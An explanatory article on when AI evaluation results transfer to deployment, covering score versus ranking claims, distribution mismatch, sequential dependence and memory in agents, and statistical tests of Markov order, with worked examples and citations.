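# Whether Evaluation Environments Must Match Deployment for Results to Transfer

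## What does it mean for an evaluation result to transfer?

Developers usually test an AI system in one setting and then use it in another. A robot controller passes tests in a simulator and then moves a real arm. A language model answers a fixed set of questions and then answers whatever users type. The evaluation environment is the setting of the test, real or simulated. Deployment is the setting of use, including the process that produces the situations the system encounters. An evaluation result transfers when it also holds in deployment. Results often fail to transfer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in the real world.

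In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose them, such as "brake when an obstacle is closer than two metres".

### Same score, same ranking, or failures below a limit

"The result transfers" is too vague to check, because one test can support at least three different claims. The first is that the score will hold, so an agent that solves 80% of the test cases will solve about 80% of the cases in deployment. The second is that the ranking will hold, so if agent A beat agent B in the test, A will beat B in deployment, even if their scores change. The third is that the agent's failure rate in deployment will stay below a limit, such as one case in a thousand.

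Claims about scores, rankings and limits can hold or fail separately. If every agent loses twenty points in deployment, the score claim fails but the ranking claim holds. If two agents score 80% and 81% in the test and each score changes by one point in deployment, the scores transfer almost perfectly, but the ranking may reverse. The limit claim is one-sided, so it still holds if an agent does better in deployment than in the test.

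*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has a theorem showing that a language model that grades other models' answers can get the average score right and still pick badly among the candidate answers to a single question, and that the reverse can also happen. This is because errors on individual questions cancel out in an average but not in a single pick.

A benchmark score is ambiguous even before we consider deployment. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not over the population, because estimating accuracy over the population adds uncertainty about which questions were sampled. Deployment may not resemble that population.

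Car fuel tests are an example where one sense of transfer holds and the others fail. Every new car model in the EU goes through a standard laboratory test, which, according to the European Environment Agency, is meant to represent real driving and to give comparable results between vehicles. The test should therefore get both the score and the ranking right. The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) compared the official values with readings from on-board meters in 617,194 cars first registered in 2021.

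| Type of car | Fuel in the lab (l/100 km) | Fuel on the road | CO2 in the lab (g/km) | CO2 on the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol | 6.38 | 7.89 | 145.3 | 179.8 |
| Diesel | 5.82 | 6.88 | 153.2 | 181.0 |
| Plug-in hybrid | 1.69 | 5.94 | 39.6 | 139.4 |

By fuel use, the order is the same in the laboratory and on the road: hybrids burn least, then diesel, then petrol. The scores are wrong for all three types, by about 24% for petrol and 252% for hybrids. A limit claim can fail completely. Set a ceiling of 100 g of CO2 per km, and the average hybrid passes easily in the laboratory and breaks the ceiling on the road. (This is a ceiling on an average rather than on a failure rate, but the logic is the same.)

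The ranking is also more reliable between types of car than between makers. The average gap for petrol cars ran from 10% to 32% depending on the manufacturer. One maker's cars that test at 6.0 litres with a 32% gap would use 7.9 litres on the road, more than the 7.2 litres used by another maker's cars that test at 6.5 with a 10% gap. The exact gaps are somewhat uncertain because the data cover only 7.2% of that year's new cars and over-represent heavy ones from a few manufacturers, but this seems unlikely to explain a hybrid figure that is off by a factor of 3.5.

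### The mix of situations

The Commission attributes much of the hybrid error to the share of distance that the official value assumes is driven on electricity, because drivers recharge much less than the formula assumes. The two environments therefore differ in how often a situation occurs, in this case driving on battery power. Statisticians call the frequencies of situations, ignoring their order, the marginal distribution. Two environments can also differ in the order of situations, in how they respond to the agent's actions, and in what the agent can observe.

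An evaluation can rank two models in the wrong order just because its mix of situations differs from the mix in deployment. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 60%. On a test with nine easy questions for every hard one, A leads 89.5% to 87%. In a deployment where half the questions are hard, B leads 75% to 67.5%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, give a condition under which this cannot happen. Put difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. Let L be the fastest rate at which the performance difference between the two models changes along that scale. Let W be the average distance by which one would have to move the test questions to reproduce the deployment mix (the 1-Wasserstein distance). Then

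|difference on the test − difference in deployment| ≤ L × W.

If the models differ in deployment by more than L × W, the test puts them in the right order. With L = 0.5 and W = 0.1, for example, the test correctly orders any two models whose true difference is above five points. Sun and colleagues measured 25 popular benchmarks against an even spread of difficulty and found ten with W of 0.10 or more. The even spread is a neutral default that doesn't represent any actual deployment, so the rankings from these ten lopsided benchmarks may still be right for a particular use. To apply the bound, an evaluator also needs some idea of L, which means knowing how both models do across the whole range of difficulty.

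### The order of situations

That bound doesn't depend on the order of the questions, because an average of fixed scores is the same in any order. For some agents, though, order matters a great deal.

Take a weather station that runs on solar power. One sunny day fills its battery, and a full battery carries it through two cloudy days. On the third cloudy day in a row it shuts down, and it stays down until the sun returns. Here are two records of twelve days, with G for a good (sunny) day and B for a bad (cloudy) one:

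```
Scattered:  G B G G B G G G B G B G
Clustered:  G G G G G B B B B G G G
```

Both records have eight good days and four bad ones. The station runs throughout the scattered record but shuts down for two days of the clustered one. An evaluator who tests the station one day at a time, always starting from a full battery, sees it work on good and bad days alike and predicts no shutdown in either record. Running the station through a shuffled version of the clustered record helps only a little. Four bad days can fall among twelve in 495 ways, and only 81 of those contain three or more bad days in a row, so one shuffle has about a 16% chance of revealing a shutdown that the real order always produces.

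The shuffle removes the dependence structure, which is how the chance of the next situation depends on earlier ones. Counting which day followed which shows this structure.

| Today | Bad tomorrow (scattered) | Bad tomorrow (clustered) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Bad | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Each column summarizes a transition matrix, the table of probabilities of each next state given the current state. The chance of a good day tomorrow is the remaining probability. Eleven transitions are far too few to establish anything about a real climate, but this is the contrast to look for.

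Several terms describe how much memory a process has, and they are easy to mix up:

- Cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Repeated throws of one die are i.i.d.
- A sequence is exchangeable when its probability does not change if someone reorders it. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent: an ace on the table makes the next ace less likely, yet ace-then-king is exactly as likely as king-then-ace. Shuffling a test set at random makes it exchangeable, whatever process the cases came from.
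- A process is stationary when its probabilities do not change over time. A stationary climate can have long cloudy spells, but it cannot have seasons.
- In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the last k states, and k is the order of the chain. Snakes and ladders has order 1, because the next square depends on the present square and the die, and not on the route there. An i.i.d. sequence has order 0. If rain tomorrow depends on the weather both today and yesterday, the order is 2.

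*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that work on supervised learning often assumes that training and test data are drawn independently from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). Under some conditions, this assumption does no harm even when the real process has memory. The station does not meet those conditions, because its battery charge today depends on yesterday's weather.

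### How the environment responds to actions

The station's actions don't affect the weather, but users, road traffic and opponents in a game react to what an agent does. The standard model for such reactive cases is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In chess against an opponent with fixed habits, for example, the next position the player faces depends on the current position and the player's move. If the action doesn't affect the next state, the states of an MDP form an ordinary Markov chain, as with the weather.

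When an agent's actions affect what it faces next, two agents in the same deployment can end up facing different situations. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a constructed example of two language models that draft emails. Each model starts with a hundred users who make a routine request, and a draft counts as a success if it is usable. If the draft is unusable, the user leaves. If it is usable but generic, the user makes another routine request. If it is excellent, the user trusts the model with something difficult.

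Both models produce usable drafts for 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the newer one 70%, so the newer model is at least as good on both types. In the first round, each model receives 100 routine requests. An excellent draft leads to a difficult request in the second round, while a draft that is only usable leads to another routine one. The newer model produces 80 excellent drafts and the older model 10, so the newer model then receives 80 difficult requests and 10 routine ones, while the older model receives 10 difficult and 80 routine. As a result, the newer model succeeds on 72.2% of its second-round requests and the older model on 83.3%. Averaged across the two rounds, the older model has the higher success rate, 86.65% against 81.1%.

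A fixed benchmark compares the models on a common set of prompts, while a live experiment compares each model on the prompts it elicits. Li shows that the two estimates converge to different quantities, so collecting more data does not make them agree. Neither estimate is wrong, but a platform that wants the more capable model should prefer the newer one here, and it would choose the wrong one if it treated the live success rate as a measure of capability.

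For the main results, Li assumes that each prompt depends only on the model's previous response. This is a strong simplification, since real users remember more than the last reply. A reversal is still possible without this assumption, because longer memory only gives users more ways to adapt.

### What the agent can observe

In the last kind of mismatch, the environment is the same but the agent observes it differently. In a simulator, the weather station's controller might receive the battery's exact charge. In the field, it gets a reading from a cheap sensor, so a policy that starts saving power at 20% charge may act too late.

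Robotics has many cases like this. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on grasping with robot hands, points out that simulators often supply the exact position of an object and the exact angles of the joints. On a real robot, those measurements are noisy, with errors from camera calibration, changing light and objects that block the view. This can be modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that may not fully reveal the true state. With perfect sensors, the POMDP reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, so a simulator that supplies the exact state can make the problem easier.

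Other surveys classify the differences another way. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists the initial states, dynamics, reward and observation function as the parts of an MDP that can vary between training and testing. "Dynamics" there covers both the order in which situations arise and how the environment responds to actions. A changed reward is a different sort of problem because the evaluator and the user then disagree about what counts as success, and a more realistic test won't resolve that.

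### How much has to match?

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) take the strict view that the deployment distribution defines the population to which an evaluation claim applies, and that specifying it is "part of the claim itself". Their example is automated driving. California collected reports of disengagements, the moments when a test vehicle leaves automated mode, and people have used the counts to compare companies. But companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a low rate may reflect an easy route. Federal crash reports lack a common measure of exposure, so a larger fleet produces more reports even if it is no less safe. Both sources are useful for spotting failures, but Lin and colleagues argue that neither can rank systems without further assumptions. They want evaluators to start with the claim and then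 ask what data it needs. This is a position paper with no experiments, and its examples are records from use rather than tests before release.

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make a similar point about conversations with language models. Past conversations alone do not determine the process that will produce future inputs, because those inputs depend on users' choices, the model's replies and the design of the interface. They argue that a benchmark average guarantees nothing about deployment unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test to use. They allow that a narrow, well-defined workflow may provide such a justification.

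On a looser view, a test need only preserve what the decision depends on. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the reality gap, which is the difference between simulator and world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's results in the two:

performance gap = |expected return in simulation − expected return in reality|.

The reality gap depends only on the two environments, but the performance gap also depends on the policy, so the same flawed simulator can give very inaccurate results for one policy and nearly accurate results for another. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of the real world is impractical and unnecessary, because a policy that is robust to the differences can still transfer. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) similarly argues that because leaderboards exist to inform deployment decisions,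 evaluators should check whether the order of the systems holds on new cases. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) appears to have found that rankings hold up better than scores.

The two views are closer than they sound, and they differ mostly about the burden of proof. Lin and colleagues ask evaluators to state the conditions of use, not to replicate them, and Aljalbout and colleagues do not claim that any simulator will do. On the strict view, an evaluator who has not tested under the conditions of use can claim nothing about them without more evidence. On the looser view, an untested difference matters only if it could change the decision, and the evaluator may argue from knowledge of the agent that it could not. To make that argument, the evaluator has to know which differences affect the agent. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that the station's battery lasts for two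 cloudy days may shuffle the days in the test instead of keeping the cloudy spells intact, and about five times in six will see nothing wrong.

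## When can independent test cases stand in for a process with memory?

Shuffling the days hides the weather station's weakness because the station carries charge from one day to the next. For an agent that carries nothing over, shuffling can be harmless. Three conditions are enough to guarantee this:

- The agent chooses its action from the current observation alone.
- Its actions do not influence which situations come next.
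- The result of interest is the average score per step, and the score at each step depends only on the situation and the action at that step.

When all three conditions hold, the process affects the expected score only through its marginal distribution. An evaluator can then test on independent cases, however long the real process's memory, as long as each kind of case makes up the same share of the test as it does of the real process.

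### Why the order drops out of an average

Write g(s) for the agent's expected score in situation s. Because the agent acts only on what it currently observes, g(s) is the same number whether s comes first, last or after ten situations just like it. If s_t is the situation at step t, the expected score at that step is the sum over all s of P(s_t = s) × g(s). The expected average over n steps is then

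(1/n) Σ_t Σ_s P(s_t = s) g(s) = Σ_s μ(s) g(s),

where μ(s) is the average of P(s_t = s) over the n steps. This μ is the marginal distribution. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the order of the situations, so two processes with the same μ give the agent the same expected score.

The proof uses linearity of expectation, the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms depend on each other. The second condition makes μ the same for every agent. If actions could change what comes next, each agent would have its own μ, and no single test set could have the right proportions for all of them.

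The result holds even if the agent chooses at random or its sensors are noisy. It also holds for a non-stationary process, such as a climate with seasons, if the test contains each season's weather in the right proportion. Rankings by expected score transfer too, because every agent's expected score does.

A made-up process with two states, easy and hard, shows what goes wrong without the conditions. The next step is hard with probability 0.7 after a hard step and 1/30 after an easy one, so 10% of steps are hard overall (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.1). Hard spells last 3.3 steps on average, compared with 1.1 if the steps were independent and still 10% hard.

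An agent that solves 95% of easy steps and 50% of hard ones has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%, both in this process and on independent cases.

### A thousand steps may be worth two hundred

The invariance result is about the expected score. The average score over any finite record differs from the expected score, and clustering usually increases the difference.

In the two-state process, the correlation between one step and the next (the lag-one correlation) is ρ = 0.7 − 0.033 = 0.667. The correlation between steps k apart is ρ^k. If σ² is the variance of a single step, the variance of the mean of n steps is approximately

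(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The last factor is 1.667/0.333 = 5, so a record of 1,000 consecutive steps measures the share of hard steps about as precisely as 200 independent steps would. The observed share will fall within about 4.2 percentage points of the true 10% in 95% of such records, compared with 1.9 points for 1,000 independent steps.

The factor of five applies to quantities that the state completely determines. The score of the agent above also varies by chance within each state, because the agent fails some easy steps and solves half the hard ones. Only about 21% of the variance in its step-by-step score comes from the state. If the chance variation is independent from step to step, which needs to be checked separately, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of 1.85 rather than 5, and 1,000 steps give as much information as about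 540 independent ones.

This matters most for limits on failures. The agent fails on 9.5% of steps on average. Suppose its developer promises a failure rate below 12% in every block of 1,000 steps. If steps are independent, the failure rate will reach or exceed 12% in roughly 0.4% of blocks. In the two-state process, this will happen in roughly 2.4% of blocks, although the long-run failure rate is the same.

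Nobody knows the exact correlations in most real processes, but a bound may be available. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that adjust themselves to a stream of unlabelled data. It assumes that the influence of the past on the probability of any future event shrinks at least as fast as r^i over i steps, for some r below 1. A batch of B dependent samples is then worth at least B/C independent ones for estimating the average update to the model, where C = 1 + 4√r/(1 − √r). The two-state process satisfies the assumption with r = 0.667, which gives C = 18.8, so 1,000 steps are worth at least 53 independent samples. The true figure is 200. The bound is loose because it covers every process whose memory fades at least that fast.

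### Failures that need a run of bad luck

The third condition fails when a user cares about something other than an average of separate scores. A user of the weather station, for example, cares how often three bad days come in a row.

In the two-state process, the chance that three given consecutive steps are all hard is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. If the steps were independent, it would be 0.1³ = 0.001, so a test on independent cases understates the chance by a factor of 49. Over 1,000 steps, the process produces about 30 hard spells, of which about 15 last three steps or longer. Independent steps produce about 90 hard spells, but only about one lasts that long.

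Users may also care whether performance is improving or declining. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) present three hypothetical agents, each with an average return of 10 as conditions gradually worsen. One never declines, one declines slowly, and the third starts highest and ends lowest. Because their averages are the same, only the order of the episodes distinguishes the agents, and shuffling would destroy that information. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting each agent's performance over time, with an uncertainty interval.

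### Agents that remember

Without the first condition, a test on independent cases can rank two agents in the wrong order. For example, two agents might use different rules to predict whether the next step will be easy or hard. One always predicts "easy", and the other predicts that the next step will be the same as the last.

| Rule | Right on independent steps | Right in the two-state process |
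| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "easy" | 90% | 90% |
| Same as last time | 82% | 94% |

The first rule has no memory, so it scores the same on shuffled steps as on the original process. The second is right whenever two neighbouring steps match, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time with independent steps and 0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 94% of the time in the process. Choosing by the shuffled test would therefore select the first rule, even though the second is more accurate in this deployment.

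The same thing happens with real data. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, examined popular datasets for algorithms that learn from a stream. One of these, Electricity, asks whether the price of power in New South Wales will go up or down. Repeating the last answer would be right 51% of the time if the answers were independent. In the true order it is right 85% of the time, because prices rise and fall in long spells. Souza and colleagues compared it with a naive Bayes classifier that updates itself when its errors increase:

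| Dataset | Repeat the last answer | Trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 85.3% | 81.2% |
| Forest Covertype | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Poker-hand | 74.5% | 62.0% |

Poker-hand is the exception because its records are hands of five cards, which have no natural order. In the original file, repeating the last answer is right only 43% of the time, as one would expect if the hands were independent. The 74.5% comes from a widely used copy with the hands in a different order, and Souza and colleagues could not tell whether someone had reordered them on purpose. The mismatch is reversed here, because successive hands are related in the test but not in real play, which inflates the score of any method that exploits the relationship.

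Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found a more extreme case in a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes. A "blind" classifier that repeats the last label without using the image was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. The labels repeat presumably because people upload several photographs of the same landmark at once. The classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance when it was tested on images further ahead in the stream. They also trained a network that overfits to recent images. It scored 82% on the next images and 5% on a test of what it had retained from the whole stream.

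Hammoud and colleagues call these correlations spurious and propose scoring models only on images far enough ahead that the correlations have disappeared. This is sensible for measuring how well a model recognises landmarks. But a service that only has to label the next upload would encounter the same correlations in deployment, and a model that used them would be more accurate there. The decision to keep them in the test therefore depends on whether the claim is about recognition or about performance in that stream.

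### Agents that learn during use

When an agent's memory grows as it works, its performance can depend on how many cases came before, as well as on their order. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model that saves time by guessing a larger agent's next step or the environment's next response. On simulated household tasks, the version without memory cut the estimated waiting time by about 28% throughout, while the reduction with memory rose to over 50% within 120 tasks. A test that wiped the memory before every task would not show this gain.

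The largest reversal occurs in image classifiers that adjust themselves to the images they receive. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) tested several of these classifiers on corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, first with the classes evenly mixed and then with images of the same class clustered together. The figures are error rates.

| Method | Mixed order | Clustered order |
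| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed classifier | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| TENT | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| NOTE (designed for clustered streams) | 20.1% | 21.1% |

The fixed classifier satisfies all three conditions, and its error rate is the same in both orders. TENT and CoTTA have much lower error rates than the fixed classifier in the mixed order and much higher ones in the clustered order. Both methods rescale the network's internal signals using averages from the latest batch of 64 images. In a mixed batch, averaging separates the effect of the corruption from the content of the images. In a batch consisting mostly of trucks, the average includes much of what distinguishes trucks, so rescaling removes it. Gong and colleagues found the same problem on driving images with added rain, which were clustered because the frames were in their real order. TENT's error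 rate was 39.6%, compared with 12.3% for the fixed classifier.

For agents built on language models, the effects are smaller and their direction varies. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and consult them later. With the ReasoningBank method, the agent scored 1.5 points higher than without notes in the benchmark's default task order, though the difference was not statistically significant over three runs (p = 0.23). In shuffled orders, it scored 4.5 points lower than without notes. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard, which may help the agent build up useful notes. Ye and colleagues point out that real users may submit tasks in any order, but a random shuffle isn't necessarily realistic either, since one user's requests may well resemble each other. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that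 a learning agent scored 44.1 when similar tasks came together and 39.6 when they were shuffled, so clustering helped that agent, although it ruined TENT.

The ranking can also stay the same when the tasks are reordered. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), an agent with memory completed 63.2% of 600 household tasks in the original order and between 57.5% and 63.8% in four shuffled orders. Its lowest score was still higher than those of two reference agents, which completed 52.7% and 56.2% in the original order.

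Memory also reduces what an evaluator can learn from one run. An early success or failure changes the notes, which affect results on later tasks, so 180 tasks in one run are not 180 independent trials. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, adding a memory method increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 cases. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports that, for a learning agent, the standard deviation from task order (1.8) was larger than that from the language model's randomness (1.1). To compare learning agents, an evaluator needs several complete runs with the tasks in different orders.

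### Actions with consequences

Now suppose the agent has no memory and only its average score counts, but its actions affect which of the two states comes next. In the easy state it can act greedily, which scores 1 and makes the next step hard half the time, or carefully, which scores 0.9 and never leads to a hard step. In the hard state it scores 0 whatever it does, and the next step is always easy.

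If an evaluator draws states independently and 10% of them are hard, the greedy agent scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 and the careful agent scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the steps run in sequence, the greedy agent scores 0.67 because each easy step leads to half a hard step on average, so it spends a third of its time in the hard state. The careful agent faces no hard steps after the first moment and scores 0.90.

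Changing the share of hard cases in the test would not help. Hard steps make up 33% of what the greedy agent meets and none of what the careful agent meets, so no single share matches both. The greedy agent also does better on easy cases and equally well on hard ones, so it scores higher on any fixed mix that includes easy cases. Average scores on independent cases therefore cannot rank these two agents correctly, however many cases there are or how well they are chosen.

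Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has separate models for independent cases and processes with memory. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a situation, acts and receives a reward, but its action doesn't affect the next situation, as it can in a Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a doctor treating a series of different patients, where treating one does not affect the next one's state. This is a contextual bandit, at least if the disease isn't infectious. Treating the same patient every week is an MDP, because this week's drug affects next week's symptoms.

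Definitions of a contextual bandit differ on whether a situation may depend on the one before it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the next situation to be independent of both the action and the previous situation. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) requires only that situations evolve independently of the actions. The invariance result needs only this weaker condition, so it still holds when cloudy days cluster, provided that the agent doesn't cause them.

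An agent that always makes the best immediate choice is the best agent overall in a contextual bandit, but may not be in an MDP. An algorithm designed for bandits would produce this greedy agent, and the 2022 paper warns that such an algorithm may never learn the best policy in an MDP.

Independent test cases can still rank agents correctly when actions have only small effects on later steps. If a greedy action leads to a hard step with probability h, the greedy agent scores 1/(1 + h) in sequence. When h is below 1/9, this is higher than the careful agent's 0.90, so the independent test ranks the two correctly, though it still gets the scores wrong. *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce* (2021) similarly advises that a bandit may be the wrong model for recommending products when long-term effects are significant, but can still be a good starting point.

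The usual remedy is to treat a whole episode as one test case. The evaluator resets the environment, lets the agent act for many steps, records the total reward and repeats. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) note in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that this gives i.i.d. samples of the total reward for any fixed policy, even though the steps within an episode depend on each other. The episodes need not be very long to rank agents correctly. In this example, two steps from the easy state are enough, with the greedy agent averaging 0.75 and the careful one 0.90. Longer episodes are needed to bring the greedy agent's score close to its long-run 0.67.

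Bowling and Elelimy argue that this remedy fails for agents that never stop learning. Nobody can reset the real world to its state before the agent acted, so there are no repeated episodes to average over. They would judge such an agent by how much better it could have done with a different policy in the situations it actually met. They concede that this doesn't give a natural ranking of agents, because two agents will have met different situations. The objection is weaker for a simulator that the evaluator can reset at will, because restarting both the simulator and the agent's memory makes each complete run an independent case.

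### A checklist for independent test cases

1. **Does each kind of situation have the same share of the test as of deployment?** The remaining checks assume this, and none of them can make up for a wrong mix.
2. **Is the result an average of scores that depend on one step each?** If three hard steps in a row cause a failure, use stretches of consecutive steps as test cases. They have to be long enough to contain the run and whatever the agent does to prepare for it.
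3. **Does the agent act on the current observation alone?** Conversation history, stored notes, a battery and a sensor that averages its last ten readings all count as memory. An agent with any of these needs a test in a realistic order, with as much earlier experience as it would have in deployment. For agents that learn from their tasks, *SEA-Eval* (2026) uses ordered streams of tasks in place of isolated episodes, and *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) includes later tasks that require facts, decisions or files from earlier ones.
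4. **Would the next situation be the same whatever the agent did?** If not, let each agent act in an environment that responds, and score whole episodes.
5. **Does the claim concern the long-run average?** If it is about a particular week, or if the test cases are consecutive steps from one record, use the effective number of independent steps to work out the uncertainty.

If deployment is i.i.d., shuffled test cases are already in a realistic order, and only the fourth check can still rule out using them. An evaluator can test whether deployment is i.i.d. on a record of it. If it isn't, a "no" on any check means the result may not transfer, and the evaluator needs either a test in sequence or a reason to think the effect is too small to change the decision.

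## How is an i.i.d. model tested against a Markov model?

To find out whether deployment is i.i.d., an evaluator needs a record of it in the original order, with each step labelled by kind of situation (here, hard or not hard). The standard test compares how well two models fit the record. In the i.i.d. model, every step has the same probability of being hard. In a Markov model of order 1, that probability depends on whether the previous step was hard. We assume for now that the agent's actions do not influence which situations come next.

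### Counting transitions

Suppose a record of 201 steps contains these 200 transitions:

| This step | Next step easy | Next step hard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 174 | 6 | 180 |
| Hard | 6 | 14 | 20 |

These are the counts that the two-state process from the last section would produce on average.

The evaluator first fits both models. The best-fitting probabilities are the observed shares. The i.i.d. model has one probability, a 10% chance of a hard step (20 out of 200). The Markov model has two, a 3.3% chance of a hard step after an easy one (6 out of 180) and a 70% chance after a hard one (14 out of 20).

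The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the exact record observed. The logarithm of the likelihood is −65.0 for the i.i.d. model and −38.5 for the Markov model. The test statistic G is twice the difference, about 53. One can also compute it straight from the table:

G = 2 × Σ O ln(O/E),

where O is the observed count in each cell and E is the count expected if steps were independent, which is the row total times the column total divided by 200. The expected counts here are 162, 18, 18 and 2, so

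G = 2 × [174 ln(174/162) + 6 ln(6/18) + 6 ln(6/18) + 14 ln(14/2)] ≈ 53.0.

G is never negative, because the Markov model includes the i.i.d. model as a special case and so always fits at least as well. The evaluator therefore needs to know how large G gets by chance. If the steps are independent and the record is long, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the Markov model has extra parameters. With m kinds of situation, the Markov model has m(m − 1) free parameters and the i.i.d. model has m − 1, which leaves (m − 1)² degrees of freedom. For two kinds this is 1, and independent steps give a G above 3.84 only 5% of the time and a G of 53 or more less than once in a trillion records.

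Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived likelihood-ratio and chi-square tests of one order against a higher one, with independence against order 1 as a special case. They mainly treated repeated observations of the same chain, which is the form of a deployment log with many short user sessions. Billingsley (1961), in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*, surveyed the theory for a single long, unbroken record, which is the other form a log can take. If there are many sessions, the evaluator should not count the last step of one session and the first step of the next as a transition.

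The older chi-square statistic, Σ (O − E)²/E, has the same degrees of freedom and equals 88.9 for this table. The two statistics agree in large samples but differ here because independence predicts only two hard-to-hard transitions. *A comparison of statistical models for short categorical or ordinal time series*, by Bru, Despres and Paroissin, mentions a rule of thumb that every estimated transition probability should exceed 5%, and the 3.3% in this example fails it. Fisher's exact test avoids the chi-square approximation by calculating the probability from all tables with the same row and column totals. It gives about one in a trillion, so the conclusion stands. Goodman's *Exact Probabilities and Asymptotic Relationships for Some Statistics* (1958) linked tests of Markov order to such tables, and *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) gives an exact test of any order against the next.

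With more kinds of situation, the table soon has more cells than the record can fill. Bru and colleagues tested whether the number of cones on larch trees in the French Alps depended on the previous year. They had 31 years of data in six classes, which gives at most 30 transitions for 36 cells, so they used a model with a single parameter for memory. The next state copies the current one with probability α and is otherwise drawn afresh from the marginal distribution. The correlation between steps h apart is then α^h, and α = 0 is the i.i.d. case. The two-state process fits this model exactly, with α = 2/3. The model can only describe states that tend to persist, so it cannot describe a tree that rests after every heavy crop.

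### Choosing the order with AIC and BIC

Rejecting independence shows that the order is not 0, but the memory might extend further back than one step. The evaluator could test order 1 against order 2, then 2 against 3, and so on, but each extra test is another chance of a false positive. The usual alternative is to score every order by its fit minus a penalty for its parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a penalty of 2 per extra parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty of ln n, where n is the number of transitions. If the richer model has d extra parameters, its advantage is

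AIC: G − 2d  
BIC: G − d ln n.

In the example, the Markov model wins by 51 on AIC and by about 48 on BIC.

When two-state data are independent, AIC wrongly selects order 1 whenever G exceeds 2, which happens 16% of the time however long the record is. BIC does so about 2% of the time with 200 transitions and 0.2% with 10,000, but it is more likely than AIC to miss weak dependence in a short record.

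The comparison must include some penalty for extra parameters. In *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models of Varying Order*, Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014) generated random clicks among 26 states and found that the likelihood still rose with every increase in order. They then applied AIC and BIC to 10.8 million page visits from a game in which players move between two Wikipedia articles by clicking links. With each of the 360,417 pages as its own state, neither criterion favored an order above 0. When they grouped the pages into 25 topics, BIC selected order 2 and AIC order 3.

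The page-level result can't be literally true. Players can only follow links on the current page or go back, so the next page depends on the current one. A Markov model of order 1 on 360,417 pages has about 130 billion transition probabilities, and 10.8 million visits are far too few to estimate them. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data may explain the result. Anyone who labels deployment situations very finely will have the same problem, and a selected order of 0 may then only mean that most possible transitions were never observed.

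### Squaring the transition matrix

The Chapman-Kolmogorov check directly tests whether order 1 is enough. If it is, the two-step transition matrix equals the one-step matrix multiplied by itself. In the example, the probability that the step two places after a hard one is also hard is 0.7 × 0.7 (through a hard step) plus 0.3 × 0.033 (through an easy one), or about 0.50. The evaluator compares this with the share of hard steps in the record that were followed by a hard step two places later. If that share is 80% or 20% rather than about 50%, and the record is long enough to rule out chance, the next step depends on more than the current one.

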